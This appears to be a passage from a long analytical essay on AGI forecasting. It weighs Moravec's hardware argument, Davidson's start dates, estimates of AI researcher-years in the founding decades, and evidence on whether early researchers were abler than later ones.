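### Machines too small for any method

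The alchemists would have failed even with a perfect understanding of the nucleus, because they had no machine that could alter one. Moravec similarly argues that AI's early researchers lacked the machines they needed, whatever the quality of their theories.

He estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because the retina's job is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the brain.

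AI programs in the founding decades ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec points out that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to each AI program hardly changed. Funding for machines shrank as they got cheaper. In the late 1950s the few AI centres used the largest computers of the day. In the 1960s they bought machines costing a few million dollars, and in the 1970s they made do with ageing equipment. By the mid-1980s each researcher could have a workstation for about $10,000, but it still ran at about 1 MIPS. The gains had gone into giving more people a computer. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

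Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is rough and has changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls starting in the 1970s with the equivalent of a million MIPS. His estimate rose to 10 million in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and to 100 million when he scaled by volume instead. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 paper, counted signals between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion. The highest of these estimates is ten thousand times the lowest, but even the lowest is a million times the computing power AI programs had in the founding decades.

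All of them assume that a program would need about as much computation as the brain uses. McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's research at Stanford, disagreed. He held that existing computers were good enough and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note filed under McCarthy's initials, argues that well-programmed computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence, while the ideas of the time might fail even with a billion times the processing power.

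If McCarthy was right, researchers in the founding decades had a real chance of success, and their failure counts fully. Nobody has shown that he was wrong in principle, since that would require proving that no program could be intelligent at 1 MIPS. But researchers who waited for such a program made little progress, while machines improved at reading, speech and vision as computers became more powerful.

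Chess is close to a comparison group for Moravec's argument. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers because of the game's prestige, so these programmers escaped the thirty-year freeze. Over four decades, their programs went from playing very poorly to beating the world champion. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. Deep Blue, which beat the champion in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS of work when playing chess.

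The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, was not persuaded by such cases. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they thought processing power held those areas back, and had instead picked problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. Progress that follows computing power in the first group of problems is therefore weak evidence that it would do so in the second. Moravec answered that Newell, Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made "a giant mistake" in hoping to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He thought most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both vast computation and vast knowledge, so he considered the symbolic work misdirected as well as premature.

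Hanson also asked Moravec why, if computing power sets the pace, the field should not dismiss most researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, AGI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. Each researcher has the necessary power by year 20. Dismissing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the others moves the date up to year 19, and keeping only ten moves it up to year 14, if those ten can make all the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec doubted that they could, because many contributions depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

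Hanson concluded that if adding workers never made each one less effective, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Under that plan, a researcher-year from 1965 would be worth nothing. But ideas take time to develop and researchers build on one another's work, so a researcher-year with no chance of producing AGI can still make later ones more productive. The prematurity of early work is therefore a strong reason to lower a weight that measures what we learn from failure, but a much weaker reason to lower one that measures output.

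Small machines held back connectionist work at least as much. Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights. As late as 1984, IBM's statistical speech system, which was trained on data in the way that later prevailed, needed a mainframe running overnight to process each sentence, according to Communications of the ACM. Geoffrey Hinton helped to popularise the standard method for training networks with several layers in 1986 and later led the revival of neural networks. He has said in talks that the method took so long to succeed because labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and computers were millions of times too slow.

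### Why the count might start in 2000

Davidson's alternative start date of 2000 leaves earlier research out of the count as premature. He takes the start date to be when serious efforts to develop AGI began. If a serious effort is one that might succeed, and AGI needs roughly as much computation as the brain performs, then no serious effort was possible until that much computing power became affordable.

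Davidson's central estimate puts 85% of its weight on a start in 1956 and 15% on 2000. His high-end estimate puts 80% on 2000, and his low-end estimate uses only 1956. When he measures effort by computation instead of time or researchers, he divides the weight equally between 1956 and the date when brain-scale computing became affordable. For a forecaster who thought AGI might be fairly easy, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises his researcher-year estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 25%.

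Moravec's figures support a start in about 2000, 2008 or the 2020s, depending on the meaning of "affordable". By the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than 10 million MIPS, which meets his estimate from the 1980s but is a tenth of his estimate from 1998. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a machine of that power from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 1998 Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to exceed 100 million MIPS within ten years, but he thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on imitating one person. He therefore expected AI research to wait for cheap machines, which he dated to the 2020s.

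A start date of 2000 also gives a researcher-year in 1999 no weight and one in 2000 full weight, though computers improved only a little in between. A forecaster could instead let the weight rise with computing power, starting near zero when machines were a million or more times too slow. That would fit the evidence better, but it would require guessing how the chance of success depends on computing power.

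### Which researcher-years lose weight

The two arguments agree about hand-written programs in the 1960s and disagree about much else.

| A researcher-year spent on | If symbolic work was misdirected | If early work was premature |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules in 1965 | Lower weight | Lower weight |
| Neural networks in 1965 | Full weight | Lower weight |
| Hand-written rules in 2015 | Lower weight | Full weight |
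| Neural networks in 2015 | Full weight | Full weight |

Suppose the founding decades contained 10,000 researcher-years, 9,000 on symbolic work and 1,000 on neural networks and other learning methods, and later decades contained 50,000, of which 20,000 were symbolic. Suppose also that a discounted year counts for a tenth of an ordinary one. The misdirection discount applies to symbolic work in both periods, so it reduces the founding total to 1,900 and the later total to 32,000. The prematurity discount applies to all the founding work, reducing that total to 1,000, but it leaves the later total at 50,000 if the later machines were large enough. The founding decades are therefore worth 20% as much as the later ones before discounting, about 6% after the misdirection discount, and 2% after the prematurity discount. These numbers are invented, but the last two percentages would still differ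 for any realistic mix of work.

The discounts for prematurity and misdirection are not independent, so multiplying them takes too much off the founding decades. Multiplied this way, they would make an early symbolic year count for a hundredth of an ordinary one and reduce the founding decades to only 190 researcher-years. If the machines were too small for any method, choosing the wrong one did not reduce the chance of AGI. If McCarthy was right that 1 MIPS was enough, a successful program would have had to be extremely efficient, and hand-crafted programs worked best on machines that small. Symbolic work therefore looks least misdirected in the one case where early work had a real chance. A forecaster who already discounts the founding decades heavily for prematurity should take off little more for misdirection.

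## How many people worked on AI from 1956 to the mid-1980s

Nobody took a census of AI researchers in the founding decades, so historians and forecasters have relied on conference attendance, society membership, budgets and publication counts. Each of these covers a different group of people.

### From Dartmouth to the first large conference

Most counts start with the ten pioneers at Dartmouth, which leaves out people already working on related questions elsewhere. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests that an earlier conference, on calculating machines and human thinking, could count as the first major conference on AI. According to the article, the conference directory listed 268 experts from ten countries. Most of them presumably built or used calculating machines and had no plans to make them think. The number of AI researchers in 1956 was therefore probably more than ten,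 but far fewer than 268.

The laboratories started small. According to the National Academies, the informal agreement behind MIT's AI project in 1957 gave McCarthy and Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they helped supervise some of the six mathematics graduate students whom another MIT laboratory supported. That makes about ten people at most, including the students.

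ARPA's money expanded AI research from 1962. Project MAC, MIT's time-sharing project, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or about $770,000. If a researcher cost $30,000 a year including overheads, which is only a guess, that would have paid for about 26 people. ARPA eventually supported four leading centres (MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute) and a second tier of nine universities. If each leading centre had 26 researchers and each of the others had ten, the total would be 194.

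The first large AI conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), met in Washington in May 1969. Nilsson (2009), in *Conferences, Books, and Funding*, puts attendance at about 600. Speakers presented 63 papers, or about one for every ten attendees. Many attendees must therefore have come to listen, which makes the estimate of 194 researchers at American centres plausible.

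### Growth through the supposed winter of the 1970s

Popular histories often describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when funding and interest collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very critical report on AI for the British research council, and Britain cut its support. American funders reportedly followed.

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, found that membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), grew through the AI winter of the 1970s. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew by about 23% a year from 1973 to 1978, which should have been the worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

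Haigh suggests that the winter story comes from the people who write memoirs and give keynotes, who mostly worked at the few laboratories that depended on military money. Those laboratories did come under pressure. A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, restricted the Defense Department to research of direct military use. James Fleck, a sociologist of science, found in 1982 that after the Lighthill report DARPA, the department's research agency, moved money from robotics towards "mission-oriented direct research, rather than basic undirected research". But the National Academies report that DARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, and they quote the AI researcher Saul Amarel as saying that the Lighthill report "didn't affect this country". DARPA also spent $3 million a year for five years on speech understanding in the 1970s.

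SIGART's growth is good evidence that interest in AI kept rising, but weaker evidence that research grew. Joining cost little, and the SIGART Bulletin described part of the American field as "a diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields". IJCAI registrations grew only about 6% a year, from 600 in 1969 to nearly 1,000 in 1977. Conference attendance also depends on the city and on travel budgets, so the number of researchers probably grew at a rate between SIGART's and IJCAI's.

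| Year | People | Group counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 10 | Dartmouth pioneers |
| 1969 | About 600 | IJCAI attendees |
| 1969 | About 620 | SIGART members |
| 1973 | 1,241 | SIGART members |
| 1977 | Nearly 1,000 | IJCAI registrants |
| 1978 | 3,500 | SIGART members |

### The boom before the 1986 peak

The founding decades ended in a boom. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with $1 billion planned over ten years. US federal funding for AI, including that program, rose from $105.6 million in 1984 to $157.1 million in 1985 and $274 million in 1988.

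Federal funding gives a second way to estimate the number of researchers. If a researcher cost $100,000 to $150,000 a year in 1985, again including overheads, the federal budget would have paid for about 1,000 to 1,600 people. This estimate leaves out researchers paid by companies or foreign governments. It also includes many people whose work had little to do with general intelligence, because 60% of the 1985 money went to applied research. Strategic Computing committed about 60% of its funds to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main software and AI contractors were established defence firms.

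Haigh reports in a Communications of the ACM column that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. A count that stops at the end of 1985 therefore ends just before the peak, and most of its researcher-years come from the boom and the years leading up to it.

### People the counts miss

Pattern recognition is the largest gap. Its researchers taught machines to classify images, sounds and signals, often with statistical methods, and many worked in engineering schools. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that they formed a largely separate community from AI. A list drawn up around symbolic AI would omit Rosenblatt. It would also omit Jelinek's speech group at IBM, because the company didn't regard the group's work as AI, although ARPA had classified its own speech research as AI.

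The conferences defined the field differently. IJCAI's *Proceedings of the First International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1969) includes a session on pattern recognition and signal processing, with a paper on collecting signals from several antennas, and another session on how people and machines can solve problems together, with papers on graphics and input tablets. So the 600 attendees included some pattern recognition researchers and some people whose work would not be considered AI today.

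These counts also mostly exclude cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, even though early AI grew partly out of it. Soviet research is almost entirely missing because SIGART belonged to an American society, the federal budgets cover only American money, and the 1969 conference's sponsors were societies from the United States, Europe and Japan. Adding the missing groups could plausibly double the number of people counted for the founding decades, though much of the added work had narrower goals than AGI.

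Later counts of AI researchers cover more fields. By the 2010s the AI community was spread across about a dozen conferences in fields such as robotics, neural networks and computer vision. A forecaster who compares a narrow count from 1975 with a broad one from 2025 will exaggerate the field's growth.

### Three existing estimates

The simplest way to estimate the number of AI researchers in this period is to assume steady growth between two dates. Davidson's assumed ten researchers in 1956 and the 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019 imply growth of 13% a year. If there were 200,000 AI researchers by 2017, as a broader count suggests, growth was about 17% a year. Neither estimate uses data from the years in between.

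In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, Sinick and a co-author tried to measure how many "quality-adjusted researcher years" AI progress had taken, but they found only rough measures of quantity. AI accounted for about 10% of computer science publications from 1990 to 2010, or about 20% with language, vision and machine learning included, so the choice of definition can double the estimated size of the field.

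They did not estimate how fast the number of researchers had grown. Their best evidence on growth is the number of AI publications in the Microsoft Academic Search database, which more than doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, growing at least 15% a year. From 1995 to 2010 it rose by only about 50% every five years. They also found that SIGAI, the successor to SIGART, had just over 1,000 members in about 2013. Membership had fallen by more than two thirds since 1978 while the field grew enormously, so it can measure growth only over short periods.

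The fullest estimate comes from niplav (2025), a pseudonymous writer who wanted to know how much human effort had gone into finding a cleverer route to intelligence than deep learning. The model multiplies the 10 to 12 Dartmouth attendees by four or five to get about 49 researchers in 1956. In the model, that number grows by 8% to 15% a year in ordinary times, changes by between −5% and +10% a year in two AI winters (1974–1980 and 1987–1993), and grows by 15% to 40% a year from 2012. The total through 2025 is 150,000 to 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million.

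The mean is high because a few fast-growing scenarios produce very large totals. With each input in the middle of its range, the same formula gives about 860,000 researcher-years, of which only 7,900 fall between 1956 and 1985. The number of researchers is about 300 in 1973, 380 in 1978 and 680 in 1985.

The figure for 1978 looks low beside 3,500 SIGART members. Assuming ordinary growth instead of a 1970s winter would raise the total for the founding decades from 7,900 to about 10,600. The code also mistakenly omits the second winter for the years 1994 to 2011, so the estimated number of researchers jumps by 87% in 1994 and falls by a third in 2012. This error adds only about 4% to the overall total and doesn't affect the founding decades.

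The three curves differ much more for the present. For 2025, extending Davidson's 13% curve gives about 46,000 active researchers, and extending the 17% curve gives about 500,000. niplav's middle values give about 166,000. MIRI's data suggest that the lower figures are too low for a broad definition of AI. By about 2013 the Microsoft database listed 260,000 AI authors, while the middle values of niplav's model give only about 126,000 researcher-years by then. But if Lotka's pattern holds, most of the 260,000 wrote a single paper and may have spent only a few months on AI.

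### A range for the founding decades

SIGART membership and conference attendance can be used to estimate the number of AI researchers without relying on a single growth curve from 1956 to the present. The calculation below assumes steady growth between the known figures. After 1978 it assumes growth of 15% a year, the lowest rate consistent with the growth in publications.

| Period | People at the start | Growth per year | Person-years |
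|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1968 | 10 | 37% | 1,600 |
| 1969–1972 | 600 | 20% | 3,200 |
| 1973–1977 | 1,241 | 23% | 9,800 |
| 1978–1985 | 3,500 | 15% (assumed) | 47,800 |
| Total | | | 62,400 |

These are years of membership or attendance, so only a fraction are researcher-years. The 1969 conference had about one paper for every ten people, which suggests a low estimate of 10%. A quarter seems a better central guess. It would mean about 2,300 researchers in 1985, which is reasonable if the US federal government was funding 1,000 to 1,600 of them. Half would be a generous upper estimate, but it would make some allowance for the people SIGART missed.

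- Low: 10% × 62,400 ≈ 6,000 researcher-years
- Middle: 25% × 62,400 ≈ 16,000
- High: 50% × 62,400 ≈ 31,000

The estimate depends less on the assumed growth after 1978 than on the fraction of members who were researchers. If membership had stayed at 3,500, the total would fall from 62,400 member-years to about 43,000, and if it had kept growing at 23% a year, the total would rise to about 79,000. If a quarter of members were researchers, the estimate would be between 11,000 and 20,000 researcher-years.

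Calculating the founding decades' share of all AI research requires dividing by a total that uses a similar definition of "researcher". The table does this for each estimate. The first two rows extend Davidson's curves to 2025 at the same rate, and the last divides the middle figure of 16,000 by niplav's mean.

| Method | 1956–1985 | 1956–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 13% growth | 2,900 | 400,000 | 0.7% |
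| Davidson, 17% growth | 6,500 | 3.5 million | 0.2% |
| niplav, middle inputs | 7,900 | 860,000 | 0.9% |
| Membership and attendance | 16,000 | 1.7 million | 0.9% |

Publication counts provide a check that doesn't require a headcount for the founding decades. If publications doubled every five years until 1995 and then grew by half every five years, papers from 1985 and earlier make up about 5.5% of all AI papers up to 2010. Researcher-years up to 2010 are about 11% of the total to 2025 in niplav's model and about 16% on Davidson's 13% curve. Multiplying these shares puts the period through 1985 at 0.6% to 0.9% of all researcher-years to 2025, assuming a paper took as much work in 1975 as in 2005. If later papers took more work, as Sinick's evidence on growing teams and falling output per researcher suggests, the share would be somewhat smaller.

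A reasonable estimate for the founding decades is therefore 6,000 to 31,000 researcher-years, or about 1% of the total to date. The share could be as low as 0.2% (6,000 of 3.5 million) or as high as 4% (31,000 of 860,000).

Based on membership and attendance figures, only about 5% of the founding researcher-years came before 1971, or some 700 of the middle estimate of 16,000. That estimate counts a quarter of the headcount, which is too low for those early years, when nearly everyone in the field was a researcher. But even counting everyone gives only about 2,900 researcher-years before 1971.

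## Whether the founders were abler than later researchers or only earlier

By headcount, the founding decades account for about 1% of all AI researcher-years. Whether weighting by quality should raise or lower that share depends on how able those researchers were. The usual evidence of their ability is McCarthy's Lisp, Newell and Simon's heuristic search, and the founders' Turing Awards. We would expect these achievements from unusually able people, but also from competent people who started before the best results had been found.

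### What an early start does for a reputation

In a new field, the easy results and the important results are often the same. Somebody was going to write the first good language for handling lists of symbols and notice that a program has to prune a search tree, whether or not it was the same person. By 1990, even the ablest researcher could no longer be the first to do either. Honours and citations also tend to go to whoever came first.

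Suppose that an average researcher in 1960 produced ten times as much of lasting value as one in 2020, and that output is ability multiplied by opportunity. The early researcher may have been ten times as able, or equally able with ten times the opportunity, or anything in between. Counting prizes or citations doesn't settle which, because ability and opportunity both affect those too.

The best argument for a plain headcount is that Davidson's proportional trials already allow for the early researchers' better opportunities, so a quality weight would only need to reflect ability, which nobody has measured directly. A headcount also stops forecasters from adjusting the weight until they like the answer. Otherwise, someone who admires Minsky might multiply his decade by five, while someone who blames him for the neglect of neural networks might halve it.

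But not knowing the right weight is no reason to think it is 1. A headcount gives the founding decades too little weight if average ability fell as the field grew, and too much if it rose. To defend the headcount, a forecaster needs evidence about ability that doesn't come from counting achievements.

### Average ability as the research workforce grew

The most careful evidence of this kind covers American researchers in general. The economists Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, start from the growth in the number of US researchers, which rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, from 0.6% to 1.4% of the labour force. A sector that grows this much has to recruit people it would once have passed over. If they are weaker than the researchers already there, average ability falls.

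Pay offers two kinds of indirect evidence about researchers' ability. First, the spread of earnings should widen as a profession recruits from further down the range of ability, and the variance of researchers' log earnings rose by 0.21 over the period. Second, the pay of people who change jobs indicates the ability of a profession's last recruits, assuming that those who leave were the ones who came closest to not joining. In surveys from 2010 to 2015, researchers who left for other graduate work had earned about 8% less before moving than researchers who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had earned nearly 20% more before moving than those who stayed in other work. This suggests that research attracts abler people, and that the last people it attracts are less able than the average researcher.

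Using a model of how people choose education and careers, fitted to these figures, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Almost all of the fall comes from the growth of higher education, as the share of workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%. Researchers also became a smaller share of graduates, which offset a little of the fall.

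An updated version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), puts the fall at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021 and adds two checks that don't use pay. In the first, scientists and engineers among Americans who were young in 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude test scores than those in a similar group from 1979, while other workers' scores changed little. In the second, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 43% fewer citations on patents from the first ten years of their careers than inventors who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. The economists warn that the later inventors may have been less experienced, or may have needed to learn more before they could contribute, so the gap in citations is not purely a difference in ability.

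Evidence from Denmark is closer to experimental. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, cited by Ekerdt and Wu, found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy increased the number of places.

The 49% estimate depends on attributing the whole rise in the spread of graduates' earnings to differences in ability. Pay could have spread out for other reasons, such as larger rewards for the most successful people in every graduate job. By the economists' measure, the estimated fall would shrink by roughly 15% if the spread had grown by 10% less among both researchers and other graduates. On the other hand, the model implies that the pay advantage of a degree would have been 32% higher if graduates' average ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000, which is close to an independent estimate of 30%.

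Membership and attendance figures suggest that half of AI's founding researcher-years came after about 1981, and that most later ones date from the last fifteen years. In the updated model, average ability falls by 37.6% between 1970 and 2021, or about 0.9% a year. Over the 37 years from 1981 to 2018, that compounds to a fall of about 29%, so a founding researcher-year counts for about 1.4 later ones. The faster average rate since 1960 gives about 1.6. If all the differences between immigrant and American-born researchers reflect ability, the fall since 1970 is only 31.7%, and the weight is about 1.3. But Ekerdt and Wu find that assumption hard to believe, because it would put the average immigrant's research ability at the 95th percentile of American-born workers.

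AI was an obscure choice for a graduate in 1975 and is one of the most sought-after today, so the average ability of its researchers may have risen even as the average for all researchers fell. The national figures can't rule this out, because a small field can attract abler people from other fields while the overall average falls.

### How much of the decline is due to harder ideas

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues provide the best-known evidence on research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that in many industries, each unit of progress takes more and more research. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress has continued because research effort has grown.

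"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending by the average pay of men with at least a bachelor's degree and calls the result the effective number of researchers. Suppose two laboratories each spend $1 million on salaries in a year when the average graduate earns $100,000. One employs ten people at that salary and the other employs five at $200,000. Both count as ten effective researchers, so each person at the second laboratory counts double. If pay reflects ability, this method already adjusts for quality, and it seems that weaker researchers can't explain any of the decline in research productivity.

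Ekerdt and Wu argue that the adjustment fails when average ability changes over time, because a fall in average ability also lowers average pay. In the invented figures below, the workforce grows sixfold while average ability halves and the price of a unit of ability stays the same.

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 600 |
| Average ability | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total ability | 100 | 300 |
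| Research spending | $10 million | $30 million |
| Average pay | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Spending divided by average pay | 100 | 600 |

Total ability has tripled, but measured effort has risen sixfold, the same as the headcount. Dividing by average pay correctly compares well-paid and badly paid teams in the same year, but it hides a decline in the whole group's average ability. Bloom and his colleagues use graduates' pay rather than researchers' pay, but graduates' average ability also fell as universities expanded. In practice, their effective number of researchers grew about as fast as Ekerdt and Wu's headcount.

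This lets us roughly separate talent from opportunity. American productivity growth stayed flat or slowed between 1960 and 2017 while the number of researchers grew sixfold, so the average researcher's contribution to growth fell to about a sixth. A halving of average ability accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of three presumably comes from ideas getting harder to find. If AI was typical, an equally able researcher would have looked about three times as productive in 1960 as in 2017.

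A forecaster who weighted the founding decades by output alone would multiply their researcher-years by six, though ability justifies a factor of only two. The remaining factor of three comes from the founders having worked earlier, and proportional trials already account for that.

### What AI papers can show

Evidence from AI itself is thinner. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines 5,186 papers from twelve long-running journals and conferences between 1983 and 2023, and 1,422 prominent preprints from the last decade or so. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and they rose faster among the preprints. Studies of mathematics and economics found the same trends.

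One explanation is the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before reaching the frontier, and researchers work in larger teams to divide up what they need to know. On this account, an author in 1983 could do alone what now takes several people, without being abler than them.

But larger teams may have other causes. A commenter on the post pointed out that graduate students now have to publish more papers and can do so by collaborating. The commenter also suspected that papers had multiplied faster than researchers, which would suggest that ideas were getting easier to find. The post's author accepted that the cause could be cultural and said the evidence only slightly changed an already strong belief. The study also didn't separate researchers' first papers from their later ones, as the work on mathematics and economics did, so some of the trend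 may come from changes in who was publishing.

Neither measure is informative about ability. The length of a reference list reflects how much earlier work there was to mention, and perhaps what reviewers expected. Citation counts, which the post used only to select prominent preprints, are no better for comparing eras. Early papers had few rivals but also few readers in their first years, while recent papers compete with thousands of others for an enormous audience.

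### Young researchers in a young field

Age is another reason a founding generation may look brilliant. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes a study, by researchers there and at the University of Pittsburgh, of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. The researchers distinguished novelty, which connects existing ideas for the first time, from disruption, which replaces old ideas with new ones. As scientists aged, their work tended to become more novel but less disruptive, according to Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?*.

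Three of the four founders were in their twenties in 1956. If young scientists are more likely to overturn established ideas, some of what looks like exceptional originality may be ordinary for their age. But youth doesn't clearly favour the founding decades over the present. A field that grows by 15% a year doubles in five years, so at least half of its researchers joined within the last five. AI was growing about that fast in the early 1980s and has grown at least as fast recently, so its researchers should have been older only in the slower period in between.

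The founders' long careers can also bias comparisons with later researchers. Yu, Marschke and colleagues found that the quality of researchers' work declines throughout their careers, but that the decline is easy to miss because abler authors keep publishing for longer. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon all stayed in the field for decades, whereas most people who publish an AI paper today will leave. A fair comparison would include the founding-era researchers who wrote one paper and went into industry, who probably made up as large a share of the field as such researchers do now.

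### Comparing researchers before they entered AI

To separate talent from opportunity, a comparison needs markers of ability from before each person entered AI, when being early in the field couldn't yet have helped. Doctoral honours, competition results and job offers from other fields all qualify. The comparison would work best if it sampled everyone who joined the field in, say, 1965, 1980 and 2020, because a quality weight depends on the average researcher rather than the most famous ones.

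Comparing only the leaders favors the larger field. If ability follows the same bell curve in a field of 300 people and a field of 200,000, the best person in the small field will be about 2.7 standard deviations above average, and the best in the large field about 4.4. Today's leading researchers should then beat the founders on any fair measure, even if the two fields are equally able on average. If the founders matched today's leaders, that would be striking evidence that the early field had an unusually large share of talented people.

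Competition results are hard to compare across eras. The International Mathematical Olympiad, where several of today's leading AI researchers won medals, began in 1959, too late for any of the founders to enter. The Putnam competition for North American undergraduates dates from 1938 and covers both periods, but its entrants are a small part of the worldwide pool from which AI researchers now come.

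Doctoral pedigree is easier to trace but is a weaker measure of ability. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026) found in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* that economists with doctorates from the top American departments produced 60–75% more impact-adjusted publications than comparable graduates of other American departments. Much of a pedigree's apparent value therefore seems to come from the training. McCarthy and Minsky both earned their doctorates at Princeton, which may have made them better researchers as well as showing that they were already good.

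Recent data on AI talent have the same weakness. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked researchers in ten branches of AI by their h-index, which combines how much a person has published with how often others cite it. The study took about the top 0.2% in each branch, some 2,000 scientists, and traced more than 30,000 of their students and postdoctoral researchers, about 22,000 of them in the United States. These graduates spread across many industries rather than going disproportionately to the largest technology companies, and firms that hired them became 8–13% more productive.

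That is useful evidence that elite training matters to employers, and it suggests that the biggest companies have not hired all the talent. But the scientists made the list through their work in AI, and most of the students trained in AI, so the data can't show how able either group was when they entered the field. A count of AI's elite by h-index would also grow automatically with the number of authors, because the researchers defined the elite as a fixed percentage of them.

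The pay of people who switch careers is a more promising marker of ability. Ekerdt and Wu's comparison of movers and stayers could be repeated for AI alone, using what people earned in their previous field just before leaving it. If physicists who moved into AI in 1980 had earned 20% more than those who stayed in physics, and those who moved in 2020 had earned 20% less, that would support giving the founding decades extra weight. The opposite pattern would support a discount. Being early in AI would have little effect on the comparison, because it uses pay from before the move. The comparison would miss people who came straight from university, who are now a large part of the field.

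The founders' work in other fields is partial evidence of their ability. Simon won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his research on organisations, and Minsky invented the confocal microscope. Neither success came from being early in AI, so it is hard to believe that the founders were ordinary people with good timing. But these successes show little about the several thousand people who made up most of the field by 1985.

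### The weights the evidence allows

The highest reasonable weight for a founding researcher-year, based on ability, is about 2. It applies the whole 52.6% fall in researchers' ability between 1960 and 2021, which makes one researcher in 1960 worth about 2.1 in 2021, to every founding researcher-year. That is generous, since most of those years came two decades after 1960. Patent evidence comparing inventors who started in the 1980s with those who started in the 2010s gives about 1.8, and part of that is presumably due to experience and harder ideas.

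There is less data to support the lower end, because it depends on how much AI's fame has improved its recruits. Suppose 5% of researchers in the founding decades were exceptional and each produced ten times the ordinary output. For the average researcher now to produce twice as much as the average founder, about 21% of the present field would have to be exceptional, or some 42,000 people in a field of 200,000, which seems too many. A founding weight of 0.7 would require about 12%, which is still high but easier to imagine. A weight below 0.7 is possible, but a forecaster would need evidence for it beyond the field's popularity.

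The defensible range for the ability weight is therefore about 0.7 to 2. The most likely values lie between 1 and 1.5, because the national decline raises the estimate and AI's growing attraction brings it back towards 1. A plain headcount, which uses a weight of 1, remains a sensible default, although the evidence leans slightly towards giving the founders more.

A higher weight may be right for the few dozen people who worked on AI in its first years, when the founders were a large part of the field. A weight of 3 for everything before 1971 would be hard to refute. But those years contain about 5% of the founding researcher-years, so tripling their weight would raise the total for the founding decades by only about 10%.

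The range for the founders' relative ability, 0.7 to 2, spans a factor of nearly three. Estimates of researcher-years in the founding decades run from 6,000 to 31,000, a factor of about five. A better count of researcher-years would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than a perfect measure of ability.

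## How much of today's AI rests on founding-era work

Counting researchers and measuring their ability, even perfectly, would not show how relevant their work was to AGI. Nobody can measure that relevance directly because nobody has built AGI. The best substitute is to ask how much of the founding decades' work remains in the strongest systems of 2026.

Today's AI systems are mostly large neural networks. Developers train a network to predict the next word of a text, then train it further by rewarding good answers. They often let it use symbolic tools such as programming languages and proof checkers.

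### Artificial neurons and backpropagation

The artificial neuron is older than AI. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Neurons spike back*, a history of the rivalry between symbolic AI and connectionism, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) note that deep learning papers still cite this work as their starting point. McCulloch and Pitts's work also became central to cybernetics. McCarthy later said he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from cybernetics.

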